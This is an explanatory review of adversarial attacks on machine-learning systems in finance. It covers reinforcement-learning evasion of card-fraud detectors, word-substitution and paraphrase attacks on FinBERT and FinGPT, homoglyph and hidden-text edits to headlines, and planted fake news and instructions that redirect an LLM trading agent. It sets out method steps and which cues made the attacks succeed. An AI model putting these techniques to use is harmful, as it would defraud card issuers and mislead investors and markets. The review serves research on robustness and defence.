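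Evidence about real fraudsters supports part of this case. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) used industrial data to model how fraudsters act on the information they have, and concluded that they know little about the cards they steal.

Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) then tested existing attacks under conditions closer to card fraud. A naive attack that sampled at random did better than every established method they tried. Those methods use many queries to keep the altered record close to an original, which is pointless if nobody compares the two. Their weaker results therefore don't show that fraud models are safe.

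### FRAUD-RLA

An attack designed for these limits has to learn from its failures and make money at the same time. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. They divide a payment's fields into those the thief controls, those the thief knows but can't change, and those the thief can't see. Each attempt runs as follows:

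1. The program receives the known fields of a new payment, such as fixed details of the card.
2. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units turns them into a normal distribution over the controllable fields. It sets the correlations as well as the averages, because a high amount, for instance, is more normal in a luxury shop.
3. The program draws values from this distribution and submits the payment.
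4. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the system flags it. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, then adjusts the network so that successful choices become more likely.

The program needs no training data, gradients or fraud scores. The researchers compared it with mimicry, which needs a sample of genuine payments because it draws the controllable fields from a distribution fitted to them. They tested both attacks against random forests and neural networks, using simulated payments from the Fraud Detection Handbook's generator and the real European card data. The table gives the percentage of frauds that passed, counted from the first attempt.

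| Target and fields controlled | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, forest, all fields | 15 | 37 | 75 | 86 |
| Simulated, forest, no customer or terminal history | 24 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Simulated, network, all fields | 72 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Simulated, network, no customer or terminal history | 80 | 93 | 97 | 33 |
| Real, forest, all fields | 87 | 90 | 91 | 99 |
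| Real, forest, a quarter of fields | 46 | 57 | 64 | 34 |
| Real, network, a quarter of fields | 88 | 94 | 96 | 26 |

In the two rows on real data where the thief controls a quarter of the fields, the thief can see another quarter but not the remaining half.

The program improves more than the running totals show. In the first row, it got about 88% of its last 3,000 frauds past the forest, slightly more than mimicry did. But it failed in 630 of its first 1,000 attempts, and in this model each failure blocks a card.

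The second and fourth rows are the most relevant to an ordinary thief. The random forest missed 18% of frauds before any attack, so an increase to 28% is modest, and mimicry did almost as well. Against the neural network, the program succeeded in 97% of 4,000 attempts, losing only about 120 cards.

These results seem to contradict Kantchelian and colleagues, who found tree ensembles the least robust, but the two studies measure different things. Kantchelian and colleagues measured how small a change can fool the model when the attacker knows everything about it. FRAUD-RLA puts no limit on the size of a change but restricts which fields the attacker can set. A forest could be easy to fool with a tiny change in the right field and still resist an attacker who can't set that field.

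The test system also rejected any payment with a field among the 10% most extreme values in the training data, and the network results are hard to reconcile with this rule. Frauds in the European data often have extreme values, and in the last row the program couldn't change three quarters of the fields. Many payments should have broken the rule whatever the program did, yet 96% passed. Perhaps the rule covered only the fields the program could change. That would also help explain why the program did better against the simulated network when it controlled fewer fields.

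The setting was artificial in other ways. Half the payments in each dataset were fraudulent. In the real data, the researchers chose at random which fields the thief controlled. There were no categorical fields, and the thief could make unlimited attempts. For reasons like these, Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not ready for use against a real system.

The immediate reward may be the most important simplification. The card system described at the start scores payments after authorising them, so the program would record a reward of 1 even if the payment was already being sent to an investigator. Lunghi and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work.

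## Turning gradients into word changes

A gradient attack on transaction records can round each altered number to the nearest valid value, but text has no equivalent values to round to. FinBERT's vocabulary has only 30,522 tokens, so almost every point in its embedding space corresponds to no token, and FGSM moves an embedding to one of these points.

Replacing a perturbed embedding with the nearest real word can undo an attack, as a toy model with invented numbers and two-dimensional embeddings shows. The model labels "Operating profit fell" as negative with a logit margin of 1.2. The logit margin is the logit of the current label minus the highest other logit, so the label changes when the margin drops below zero. The embedding of "fell" is (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient of the margin there is (2, 1). FGSM lowers both coordinates by ε, which lowers the margin by 3ε if the gradient stays constant.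 At ε = 0.5, the embedding is (0.5, 0.0) and the margin is −0.3, so the label changes. The nearest word in the toy vocabulary is "dipped", at (0.9, 0.1). Using that word raises the margin to 0.6, and the model labels the sentence negative again.

### The first-order substitution rule

The attacker can avoid rounding by scoring only real words. For each candidate, the estimated change in the margin is

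(new embedding − old embedding) · gradient of the margin

and the best replacement is the word with the lowest result. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this rule in a slightly different form. They used the loss instead of the margin and described each token by a one-hot vector. The two versions rest on the same approximation, because the model finds an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by its embedding table.

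| Replacement for "fell" | Embedding | Change in margin | New margin | Cosine similarity to "fell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dipped | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.94 |
| eased | (0.3, 0.4) | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.89 |
| rose | (−1.0, −0.2) | −4.7 | −3.5 | −0.96 |

Substituting "dipped" does not flip the label. Substituting "eased" does, and the sentence still reports a lower profit, so the result is an adversarial example. "Rose" also flips the label, but it changes the reported fact, so the model is right to change its answer and the result is not an adversarial example. Without further limits, the rule would select "rose".

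Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added constraints when they replaced whole words. The old and new words had to be the same part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) above 0.8. They also did not replace very common words. *OutFlip* (2021) applies the rule with similar limits. In the toy example, the similarity limit removes "rose" and keeps "eased", but real embeddings don't separate opposites as reliably, because words like "rose" and "fell" appear in the same contexts.

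These limits left few possible replacements. On a set of movie reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. Some replaced a positive word with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific", in a review that was negative overall.

The rule's main advantage is speed. One forward pass and one backward pass score every possible replacement at every position. For a text of 43 tokens and a vocabulary the size of FinBERT's, trying each replacement separately would take about 1.3 million forward passes. However, the scores are linear estimates, which may be inaccurate when the two words are far apart in the embedding space, so the attacker still has to run the model on the chosen text. A second replacement also needs a new gradient, since the first has changed the context. HotFlip recomputes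 the gradient after each change and keeps several partly altered texts as candidates in case the best first change doesn't lead to a successful attack.

HotFlip's main experiments changed single characters. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" made a character-level classifier switch its label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The attack needed to change about 4% of the characters on average. The misspellings barely affected crowd workers, who classified the clean stories with a median accuracy of 87.5% and the altered ones with 85.7%. They affected the model because it builds each word's vector from its letters. After "local" became "loral", the words with the closest vectors included "moral" and "coral". BERT processes fragments of words, and *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022)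 adapts character edits to such models by searching over the fragments.

### Soft tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, let the gradient work on probabilities instead of words. Their attack, GBDA, keeps a table of adjustable scores with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. It then works as follows:

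1. Add random noise to the scores and apply softmax to each row, which gives every token a probability at every position.
2. At each position, feed the model a soft token, the average of all the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities.
3. Compute a loss that falls as the wrong label gains on the right one, and add penalties for unnatural language and for lost meaning.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent, and repeat for 100 rounds.
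5. Draw real texts from the final probabilities until one fools the model.

In the toy example, a soft token that is half "fell" and half "rose" has the embedding (0, 0.15) and a margin of −1.15. It flips the label, but it isn't a real word, so it can't appear in a sentence. GBDA discourages such blends by dividing the noisy scores by a temperature. A low temperature pushes each soft token towards the word with the highest noisy score. If the scores before noise are 2 for "fell" and 1 for "eased", "fell" has the higher noisy score in 73% of the draws and "eased" in 27%.

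The penalty for unnatural language comes from a second language model, which measures how probable the altered text is. The penalty for lost meaning uses BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text, using a language model's representations of the tokens in context. Both penalties have gradients, so the attack can balance them against the loss at every step.

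GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.3% to 4.7%, and on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%. But in examples that Guo and colleagues print, the penalties failed to preserve the meaning. In a story about the European Union's talks with Turkey on joining, the attack replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona". In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attack changed a sentence about a pesticide's maximum concentration from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". The model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which may well be correct for the new sentence. The study relies on automatic similarity scores and reports no human ratings.

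### Searching without gradients

The best-known attacks on text use no gradients. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which needs only the target model's confidence scores. It ranks words by how far confidence in the correct label falls when each one is deleted. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it finds the 50 nearest words in a set of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence too dissimilar from the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence most and moves on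 to the next word.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to propose candidate words that fit the context. This tends to produce fluent sentences, but it can reverse their meaning, because "rose" fits after "Operating profit" just as well as "fell" does.

Guo and colleagues compared the attacks on BERT. They also tested GBDA as a transfer attack, with GPT-2 as the surrogate. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent:

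| Attack | News topics | Yelp reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| GBDA, white-box | 2.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| GBDA, transfer from GPT-2 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6 | 5.1 | 11.4 |
| TextFooler | 12.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 |

On Yelp, GBDA did better through a surrogate than with full access to BERT, probably because the transfer attack could draw up to 1,000 texts for each review and the white-box attack only 100. The transferred texts were also less similar to the originals, averaging 0.83 compared with 0.92 for the white-box attack.

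The gradient-free attacks come fairly close to GBDA, so these models are easy to fool even without access to gradients. But all of the attacks make many changes. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler replaced 22% of the words in the news stories, or about nine words in a story of average length. It also needed 357 queries per story. A company that tests wording on its own copy of a public model can easily run that many.

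### A gradient attack on tweets

In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches to attack a BERT model that labels tweets positive, negative or neutral. They tried only to make negative tweets look less negative. The attack ranks words using the gradient instead of TextFooler's deletion test, so the ranking takes one forward and one backward pass rather than a query for every word. It then tries replacements from an online thesaurus one at a time, without using the gradient to choose them.

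The attack succeeded on 5,046 tweets, or 64.86% of those the model had labelled negative, and replaced about two words in each. The model's accuracy fell from 80.33% to 70.29%. If those figures cover the whole dataset of 27,481 tweets, the model lost a net total of about 2,760 correct answers, roughly half the number of reported successes. The way Subedi and colleagues count successes could explain the gap. They include attacks that lower the model's confidence in "negative" below 0.5 but leave "negative" as the top label. They also include tweets that the model had wrongly labelled negative before the attack, and changing those labels could have raised accuracy.

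Every altered tweet had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder, but "that is pretty bad quality" still became "that is awesomely iffy quality". Subedi and colleagues say a valid attack requires agreement between human readers, but they report no human ratings.

### Whether the meaning survives

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that most of these successes come from feeding the model bad text. They examined TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and BAE. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, while BAE takes them from BERT but requires a high sentence similarity. Crowd workers saw 100 replacements from each attack, with the surrounding words included and the changed word highlighted. They rated the statement "In general,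 the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 | Success on Yelp | Success on Yelp with a word-similarity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 90.5% | already has the limit |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
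| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

The last column comes from a second test, in which Hauser and colleagues rejected any replacement whose cosine similarity to the original word was below 0.5. Three of the attacks had originally run without this modest limit, and adding it removed between about half and nearly all of their successes, so much of their reported success came from replacing words with unrelated ones.

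Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning. This is an estimate, since nobody rated the complete altered texts. They counted a text as valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and they assumed that the replacements were independent. For TextFooler, 24% of replacements were valid, so a text with two replacements has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the number of words TextFooler replaced in each text gives about 4%.

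Hauser and colleagues think the independence assumption makes the attacks look better than they are, partly because readers probably grow less tolerant as the changes add up. But the assumption could also make the estimate too low, because good replacements may cluster in sentences whose words have many close synonyms. Even in the extreme case, where all altered texts had the same number of changes and each contained either all good or all bad replacements, only 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid.

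A stronger reservation is that the workers judged whether the meaning had changed, while an adversarial example only has to keep its true label. A careful reader might say that "eased" changes the meaning of "fell", because it suggests a smaller decline, but the news is still negative. The figure of 96% to 99% therefore doesn't measure how often the correct label changed.

Jin and colleagues checked whether the label survived by having two native English speakers classify a shuffled mixture of original and altered sentences. The speakers also rated the grammar and judged whether each altered sentence was similar to its original. Jin and colleagues concluded that TextFooler preserved the meaning, the grammar and the label people assigned. But the sentiment examples in this check came from an attack on an older kind of network, and the BERT examples came from a different task. Hauser and colleagues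 suggest that the format of the check also matters, because people who compare two long texts tend to overlook a few changed words. A trader who skims headlines may overlook them too, so it isn't obvious which format suits finance.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the lists of candidates. "Recommend" can mean "commend" or "urge", and only the first makes sense in a review that says "I highly recommend it". PWWS ignores this difference. It replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news stories, and about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in some other sense. The other attacks' lists were worse. Of every 30 candidates from the embeddings that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense. For BERT, the average was 0.08 to 0.14, and the candidates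 occasionally included antonyms.

Chiang and Lee used software to identify each word's sense, and such software makes mistakes. They also treated any word outside WordNet's synonym lists as a bad candidate, which is too strict because two words can be interchangeable in a particular sentence without being listed together. Even so, most replacements are poor according to both the software-based count and the human ratings.

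Stricter limits can reject acceptable replacements. Hauser and colleagues found that an earlier proposal to require a word similarity of 0.90 and a sentence similarity of 0.98 would reject many replacements that their workers had accepted. In the toy example, a limit of 0.90 would exclude "eased", the only replacement that works.

Later work has improved the search more than the candidate words. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeatedly make the best available single change, which may be a new replacement, a swap of one replacement for another, or a return to the original word. Across 26 models, this usually took about a tenth as many queries as the evolutionary searches, with equal or better success. Restoring original words should also help limit the number of changes. But the method takes its candidates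 from existing attacks, and the researchers describe the validity of their examples as only comparable to that of earlier attacks.

The published success rates therefore overstate how often these attacks produce true adversarial examples, probably by a wide margin. The attacks are still a risk to someone who relies on the model. If 4% of TextFooler's successes on Yelp are valid, it produces a valid example for about 3.6% of the reviews it attacks, and an attacker with many texts can read the results and publish only the valid ones.

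### When two embeddings disagree

The most detailed analysis of a financial model, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), tests whether two sentences mean the same by comparing their embeddings from a reference model. A paraphrase is acceptable if its reference embedding stays within a set distance, the budget, of the original's. An acceptable paraphrase succeeds if it moves FinBERT's embedding far enough to change the label.

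For a small change u in the wording, the quantity of interest is the ratio

(squared movement of FinBERT's embedding) / (squared movement of the reference embedding) = uᵀAu / uᵀBu

The matrices A and B record how strongly each model reacts to small changes in every direction. Their top generalised eigenvalue, λ*, is the largest possible ratio of the squared movement of FinBERT's embedding to that of the reference embedding. Suppose changing the verb moves the reference embedding by 0.1 and FinBERT's by 0.3, changing the word order moves both by 0.2, and the two kinds of change don't interact. The ratios are 9 and 1, so λ* is 9. An attacker who can move the reference embedding by at most 0.1 can then move FinBERT's by up to √9 times as much, or 0.3.

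Much of this movement may not affect the label, which changes only when the embedding crosses the boundary with a competing label. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore also compute an adjusted margin, which is the distance of FinBERT's embedding from the boundary divided by the furthest the embedding can move towards it per unit of reference movement. If the distance is 0.6 and the embedding can move 2 units for each unit of budget, the adjusted margin is 0.3. The theory predicts that some paraphrase will flip the label once the budget exceeds 0.3.

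They tested the theory on the Financial PhraseBank, a standard collection of labelled sentences about business and the economy. They drew 200 sentences on which all the annotators agreed and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. A small Sentence-BERT model served as the reference. They estimated the matrices in two ways, first with soft tokens like GBDA's and then, for 185 of the sentences, with up to 40 real paraphrases each. They generated the paraphrases with an attack by Türetken and Leippold.

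λ* turned out to be a poor guide. At the median, it was about 112 times the corresponding ratio for movement towards the boundary with soft tokens, and about 30 times with real paraphrases. Because the ratios use squared movement, the differences in distance are about 11-fold and 5-fold. FinBERT's embedding can evidently move a long way without changing the label. When Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used λ* to put an upper limit on the share of vulnerable sentences, the limit reached 100% at very small budgets.

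The adjusted margin did much better. With an AUC of 0.91, it separated sentences that had a successful paraphrase within the median budget from those that didn't. Its rank correlation with the smallest budget that produced a flip was 0.58. But this test computed the margin from FinBERT's responses to the same real paraphrases whose success it was meant to predict. A fairer test would predict the success of new paraphrases and compare the adjusted margin with FinBERT's ordinary margin, which is much easier to compute and might rank the sentences almost as well.

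The theory also overpredicts flips. It implied that about 97% of the sentences were vulnerable at the largest budgets, but the real paraphrases flipped only about 39%. Part of the gap comes from the small number of paraphrases. The search flipped about 11% of sentences with four paraphrases each and 31% with 25, and the share was still rising when the paraphrases ran out. The rest comes from the straight-line approximation, which matched FinBERT's real movement in the soft-token test only up to a budget of about 0.03. Every real paraphrase was at least about 0.25 from its original. The rank correlation covers 184 sentences, supposedly those with at least one flip, which doesn't fit with 39% of 185 unless the two counts used different distance limits.

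As with the word-replacement attacks, it is unclear whether the changed sentences kept their meaning. A high ratio can mean that FinBERT is too sensitive to a harmless change, or that the reference model is not sensitive enough to a real one. If Sentence-BERT placed "Operating profit rose" close to "Operating profit fell", the ratio would be large because FinBERT had correctly distinguished them. In Hauser and colleagues' study, BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity but the worst human ratings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari report no human ratings of their paraphrases, so the meaning may really have changed in an unknown part of the 39%.

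## From a changed word to a changed trade

A paraphrase that flips FinBERT's label costs a trader money only if it also changes an order and the new order does worse than the original would have. Before placing an order, a trading system averages and filters its signals and sets position sizes, and each step can shrink or enlarge the effect of a wrong label.

### From label to order

The simple trading system described at the start buys when the average sentiment score of a day's headlines passes a set level. Suppose the level is 0.25, one headline about Acme scores 0.67, and the day's other Acme headlines average 0.30. An attacker rewrites the 0.67 headline to score 0 (neutral) or −0.67 (negative).

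| Headlines that day | Average before | After a flip to neutral | After a flip to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

With one or three headlines, either flip stops the purchase. With ten, only the flip to negative stops it, and with fifty, neither does. In the ten-headline case, the flip to negative lowers the average by only 0.13, but because of the threshold it cancels the whole order. A system that bought in proportion to the average would instead buy 40% less.

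*Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for trading shares in small US companies. It compares article summaries from the past 30 days, merges those whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and keeps only the article nearest the centre of each group. A copy of an article with one word changed would usually join the original's group. The system would then discard the copy or, if it lay nearest the centre, use it to represent all the coverage of that story. Merging therefore protects the system against large numbers of copies, but it can give the article nearest the centre more influence than a plain average would.

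The later stages limit how much a news score can affect trades. A neural network combines the score with price data to forecast returns, and the system may buy only shares that a separate rule has already selected based on price movements. No share may take up more than 40% of the portfolio. The system also stays fully invested, so a worse forecast for one company moves money to another instead of leaving it in cash. Kargarzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that the selection rule and how the money is divided matter at least as much as the choice of sentiment model.

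An attacker can counter dilution by posting more. *When bots mislead markets* reports 320 simulated tests on 1,091 financial tweets, in which bots added harmless paraphrases, exaggerated good news, exaggerated bad news or posted noise. The effect on measured sentiment varied greatly by type of bot.

### What a wrong order costs

Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% each day, and a trading system that can bet either way predicts the direction correctly with probability p. Its expected gain per bet is (2p − 1) × 1%. Reversing a bet turns this expected gain into an equal expected loss, so a reversal costs 2(2p − 1) × 1% on average.

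News-based predictions tend to have a small edge. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal* and bet on the market. They guessed the direction correctly 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money. If the market moves 1%, reversing a $10,000 bet costs an average of $6 at that hit rate and $40 at a hit rate of 60%. But an attacker who reversed only bets that would have won would cost the trader $200 each time.

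The size of a simulated loss depends heavily on whether the attack used information about the next day's prices, which a real attacker would not have.

### Quote tweets against stock predictors

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the attack in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* as the first on financial text. They attacked three neural networks, Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM, which use recent tweets and prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 shares between 2014 and 2016 and included 57,533 tweets.

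Most attacks on text edit the input directly, but a Twitter user can't edit other people's tweets. Xie and colleagues therefore let the attacker only add quote tweets, which repeat an existing tweet with a small change. The original tweets stayed in the input, along with the prices and the tweets from earlier days. In the paper's example, a tweet says that details of a company's demerger are "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The attacker's copy replaces "filled" with "exercised", and Stocknet's prediction changes from up to down. The new phrase barely makes sense, even though the attack chose from words with similar embeddings.

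The attacker has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a replacement. Xie and colleagues' main method makes these choices together:

1. Give every tweet, word and candidate replacement an adjustable weight.
2. Add weighted copies of all the day's tweets to the input, with the candidate words blended into soft tokens, as in GBDA.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the model's loss, using PGD for the tweets and words.
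4. Keep the tweet, word and replacement with the highest weights, and post the result.

A second method replaces the gradient search for tweets and words with a greedy one, which picks whichever raises the loss most. With one quote tweet and one replaced word, the success rates in percent were:

| Model | Random choice | Joint method | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5 | 16.8 | 11.8 |
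| FinGRU | 5.1 | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| FinLSTM | 11.9 | 16.5 | 19.7 |

Optimisation raised the attack's success rate by eight or nine percentage points on average over the random control. When the attacker deleted a word instead of replacing it, optimisation made almost no difference against FinLSTM. Letting the attacker use more tweets and change more words raised success only slightly. The attack worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original, which is direct evidence that the unaltered text dilutes the effect.

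Xie and colleagues then simulated an investor who starts with $10,000, spreads it over the shares that Stocknet expects to rise, and sells them a day later. After about two years, the attack had caused an additional loss of $3,200, or 32% of the starting capital. This is the difference between 75% and 43%, which are probably the final values without and with the attack. If so, the strategy lost a quarter of the investor's money even without the attack.

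Xie and colleagues also attacked only correct predictions, which a real attacker could not do, because nobody knows which predictions are correct until the next day's prices arrive. The best models for this task were then about 60% accurate. At that level, flipping 16.8% of the correct predictions and leaving the wrong ones alone lowers accuracy to 49.9%. Flipping 16.8% of all predictions makes some wrong ones right, so accuracy falls only to 56.6%. If the trading simulation also attacked only correct predictions, the 32% greatly overstates what an outsider could cause by attacking every prediction.

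The sample is also small. The test set has 1,408 cases, an average of 16 per share. It leaves out days when a share moved by less than about half a percent, which an investor could not have identified in advance. The plot of Stocknet's profits has no line for randomly chosen quote tweets, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the optimisation.

### Paraphrases against FinBERT and FinGPT

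Companies can influence a sentiment model more simply, because they write their own announcements. In *Sentiment Spin*, Leippold (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to attack dictionary methods, which count words from fixed lists of positive and negative terms. The attack succeeded on close to 99% of negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. Context-aware models such as BERT remained robust. Leippold observes that companies already adapt the language of their disclosures to machine readers.

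That robustness did not hold against an attack designed for such models. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) had GPT-4o paraphrase sentences to fool FinBERT and FinGPT, a larger language model tuned for finance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari later analysed this attack. A journal version followed in 2026, and tommijohnsen's Substack review, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reports its main results.

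According to the review, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence, and the attack ranks them by the ratio

(similarity to the original according to GPT-4o) / (similarity to the original according to the target model)

Suppose GPT-4o gives two paraphrases similarity scores of 0.95 and 0.93, while FinBERT gives them 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing GPT-4o's score by FinBERT's gives 1.06 and 1.55, so the attack ranks the second paraphrase higher. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attack tries the three best candidates on the target.

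| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the PhraseBank, original sentences | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on the PhraseBank, paraphrases | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Labels changed, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels changed, financial tweets | 54% | low forties |
| Labels changed, news headlines (SEntFiN) | 50% | low forties |

The review calls this a black-box attack because it uses no gradients, while the working paper calls it white-box. The ranking needs the target model's embeddings, so the attacker must have a copy of the model. FinBERT is public, so a copy is easy to get unless the firm has retrained the model.

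Three kinds of rewording caused the most trouble. Some paraphrases removed words such as "rose" and left only the two figures to compare. Others described a shrinking loss with "fell" instead of "narrowed", and FinBERT classified the good news as bad. Still others used "fall between" to give the range in a neutral forecast, and FinBERT reacted to "fall".

These examples suggest that many of the errors are real, because a reader would give both versions the same label. But GPT-4o writes the paraphrases, measures their similarity and checks their sentiment, so if it misunderstands a sentence, the mistake could pass all three stages. The review mentions no check by human readers. Word-replacement attacks did much worse in human ratings than in automatic scores, so the flip rates need to be checked by human readers too.

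FinGPT changed its label less often than FinBERT on all three datasets. The method was the same, although each model faced paraphrases chosen to fool it. FinGPT mostly moved from positive to neutral, and fewer than 11% of its positive predictions became negative, compared with more than 20% of FinBERT's on the PhraseBank. As tommijohnsen points out, a fund that bets on both rises and falls loses its signal when a positive label becomes neutral, but takes the opposite position when it becomes negative. A fund that only buys would skip the purchase in both cases if it acted on a single headline.

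Can Türetken's master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, studies what appears to be the same attack and reports mean absolute error, which can capture this difference. If negative, neutral and positive are coded as −1, 0 and 1, confusing positive with negative counts twice as much as confusing either with neutral. The error reached 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT.

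*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate, 93.4%, against financial models such as FinBERT on benchmarks that include the PhraseBank. The attack first searches for tokens that fool the model and then turns them into fluent text. The gap between 93.4% and 30% could come from a better search or from looser paraphrases, and determining which would require human ratings of both sets of sentences.

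These results don't show how current general-purpose models handle the same paraphrases. In the review, tommijohnsen argues that such models understand financial language, whereas FinBERT matches patterns, but doesn't test the models.

### Edits that readers can't see

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, traced the effect of altered headlines on simulated returns. One of their two kinds of edit replaces letters with homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look the same. A person still reads "profit" normally when its "o" is Cyrillic, but the tokenizer splits the altered word into unusual fragments instead of matching the familiar one. The other kind adds a clause that readers of a web page can't see but a program collecting the text still picks up.

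The two edits exploit different weaknesses. A homoglyph makes the model misread a headline whose meaning hasn't changed, as in a standard adversarial example. With a hidden clause, the model may interpret its input correctly, and the fault is in the software that collected words no reader could see.

Rizvani and colleagues tested nine models: FinBERT, FinGPT, FinLLaMA and six general language models. In a 14-month simulation, each model supplied sentiment scores to a trading system that also used a neural network's price forecast. An attacker who altered a single day's headlines lowered annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points, according to Wang and Saxena's summary in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026).

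That is a very large effect for one day. If the system would otherwise have earned 20%, it ended the year with about 15% less money than it would have had. A diversified portfolio rarely loses that much from one day's decisions. The result is easier to explain if the system held a few volatile shares, or if the altered day led it into a position that it kept for a long time. The 17.7-point loss is also the largest of several results, so it is a poor guide to the typical loss.

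### When the news itself is false

A model that reads a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest as bad news has interpreted the text correctly, so the report is not an adversarial example. Wang and Saxena studied the problem of false text with a trading agent, a program in which a language model reads news and market data and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Their agent made one call to GPT-4o mini per decision. The attacker could post text where the agent would read it but knew nothing about the agent's model or instructions.

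Across about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares, fabricated information changed the agent's decision in 62% of attempts on average, while attempts to give the agent new instructions succeeded only 14% of the time. Two templates of about 30 words worked every time on all 15 shares. A typical successful post led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power.

A success here means any change in the action or the number of shares, so merely buying a different amount counts. The attacked runs also allowed a little randomness that the original decision did not. But some versions of the posts had a success rate of 0%, so random variation probably explains little of the 62%.

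Removing a named source or the word "BREAKING" from one post cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. The agent responded to signs of credibility that anyone can type. Here the false news resembles a wording attack, since two versions of the same claim led to different trades. But a human trader might also reasonably give more weight to a report with a named source, so the difference is not purely a model error.

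The attacks' success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A fake panel of market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy. Larger models resisted only some techniques. GPT-4o ignored manipulations that relied on structure, but false facts still succeeded 93% of the time. GPT-5 did no better, because even a more capable model can't detect a false fact that is consistent with everything else it has seen.

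Trading rules can limit the damage from fake news. In simulations on historical prices, *TradeTrap* (2025) fed coordinated fake news to two kinds of agent. One adapted freely to the news, and its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. The other followed a fixed procedure, and its returns stayed stable even though the fake news still influenced its decisions.

### What simulations leave out

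Most of these trading results come from backtests, which replay historical prices that the simulated orders can't affect. This is reasonable for a small investor, but it leaves out how an attacker would profit. An attacker gains almost nothing by fooling one small fund, but can cause many funds to sell at once and bet on the fall beforehand. Those funds would also sell at worsening prices, so a backtest could underestimate their losses.

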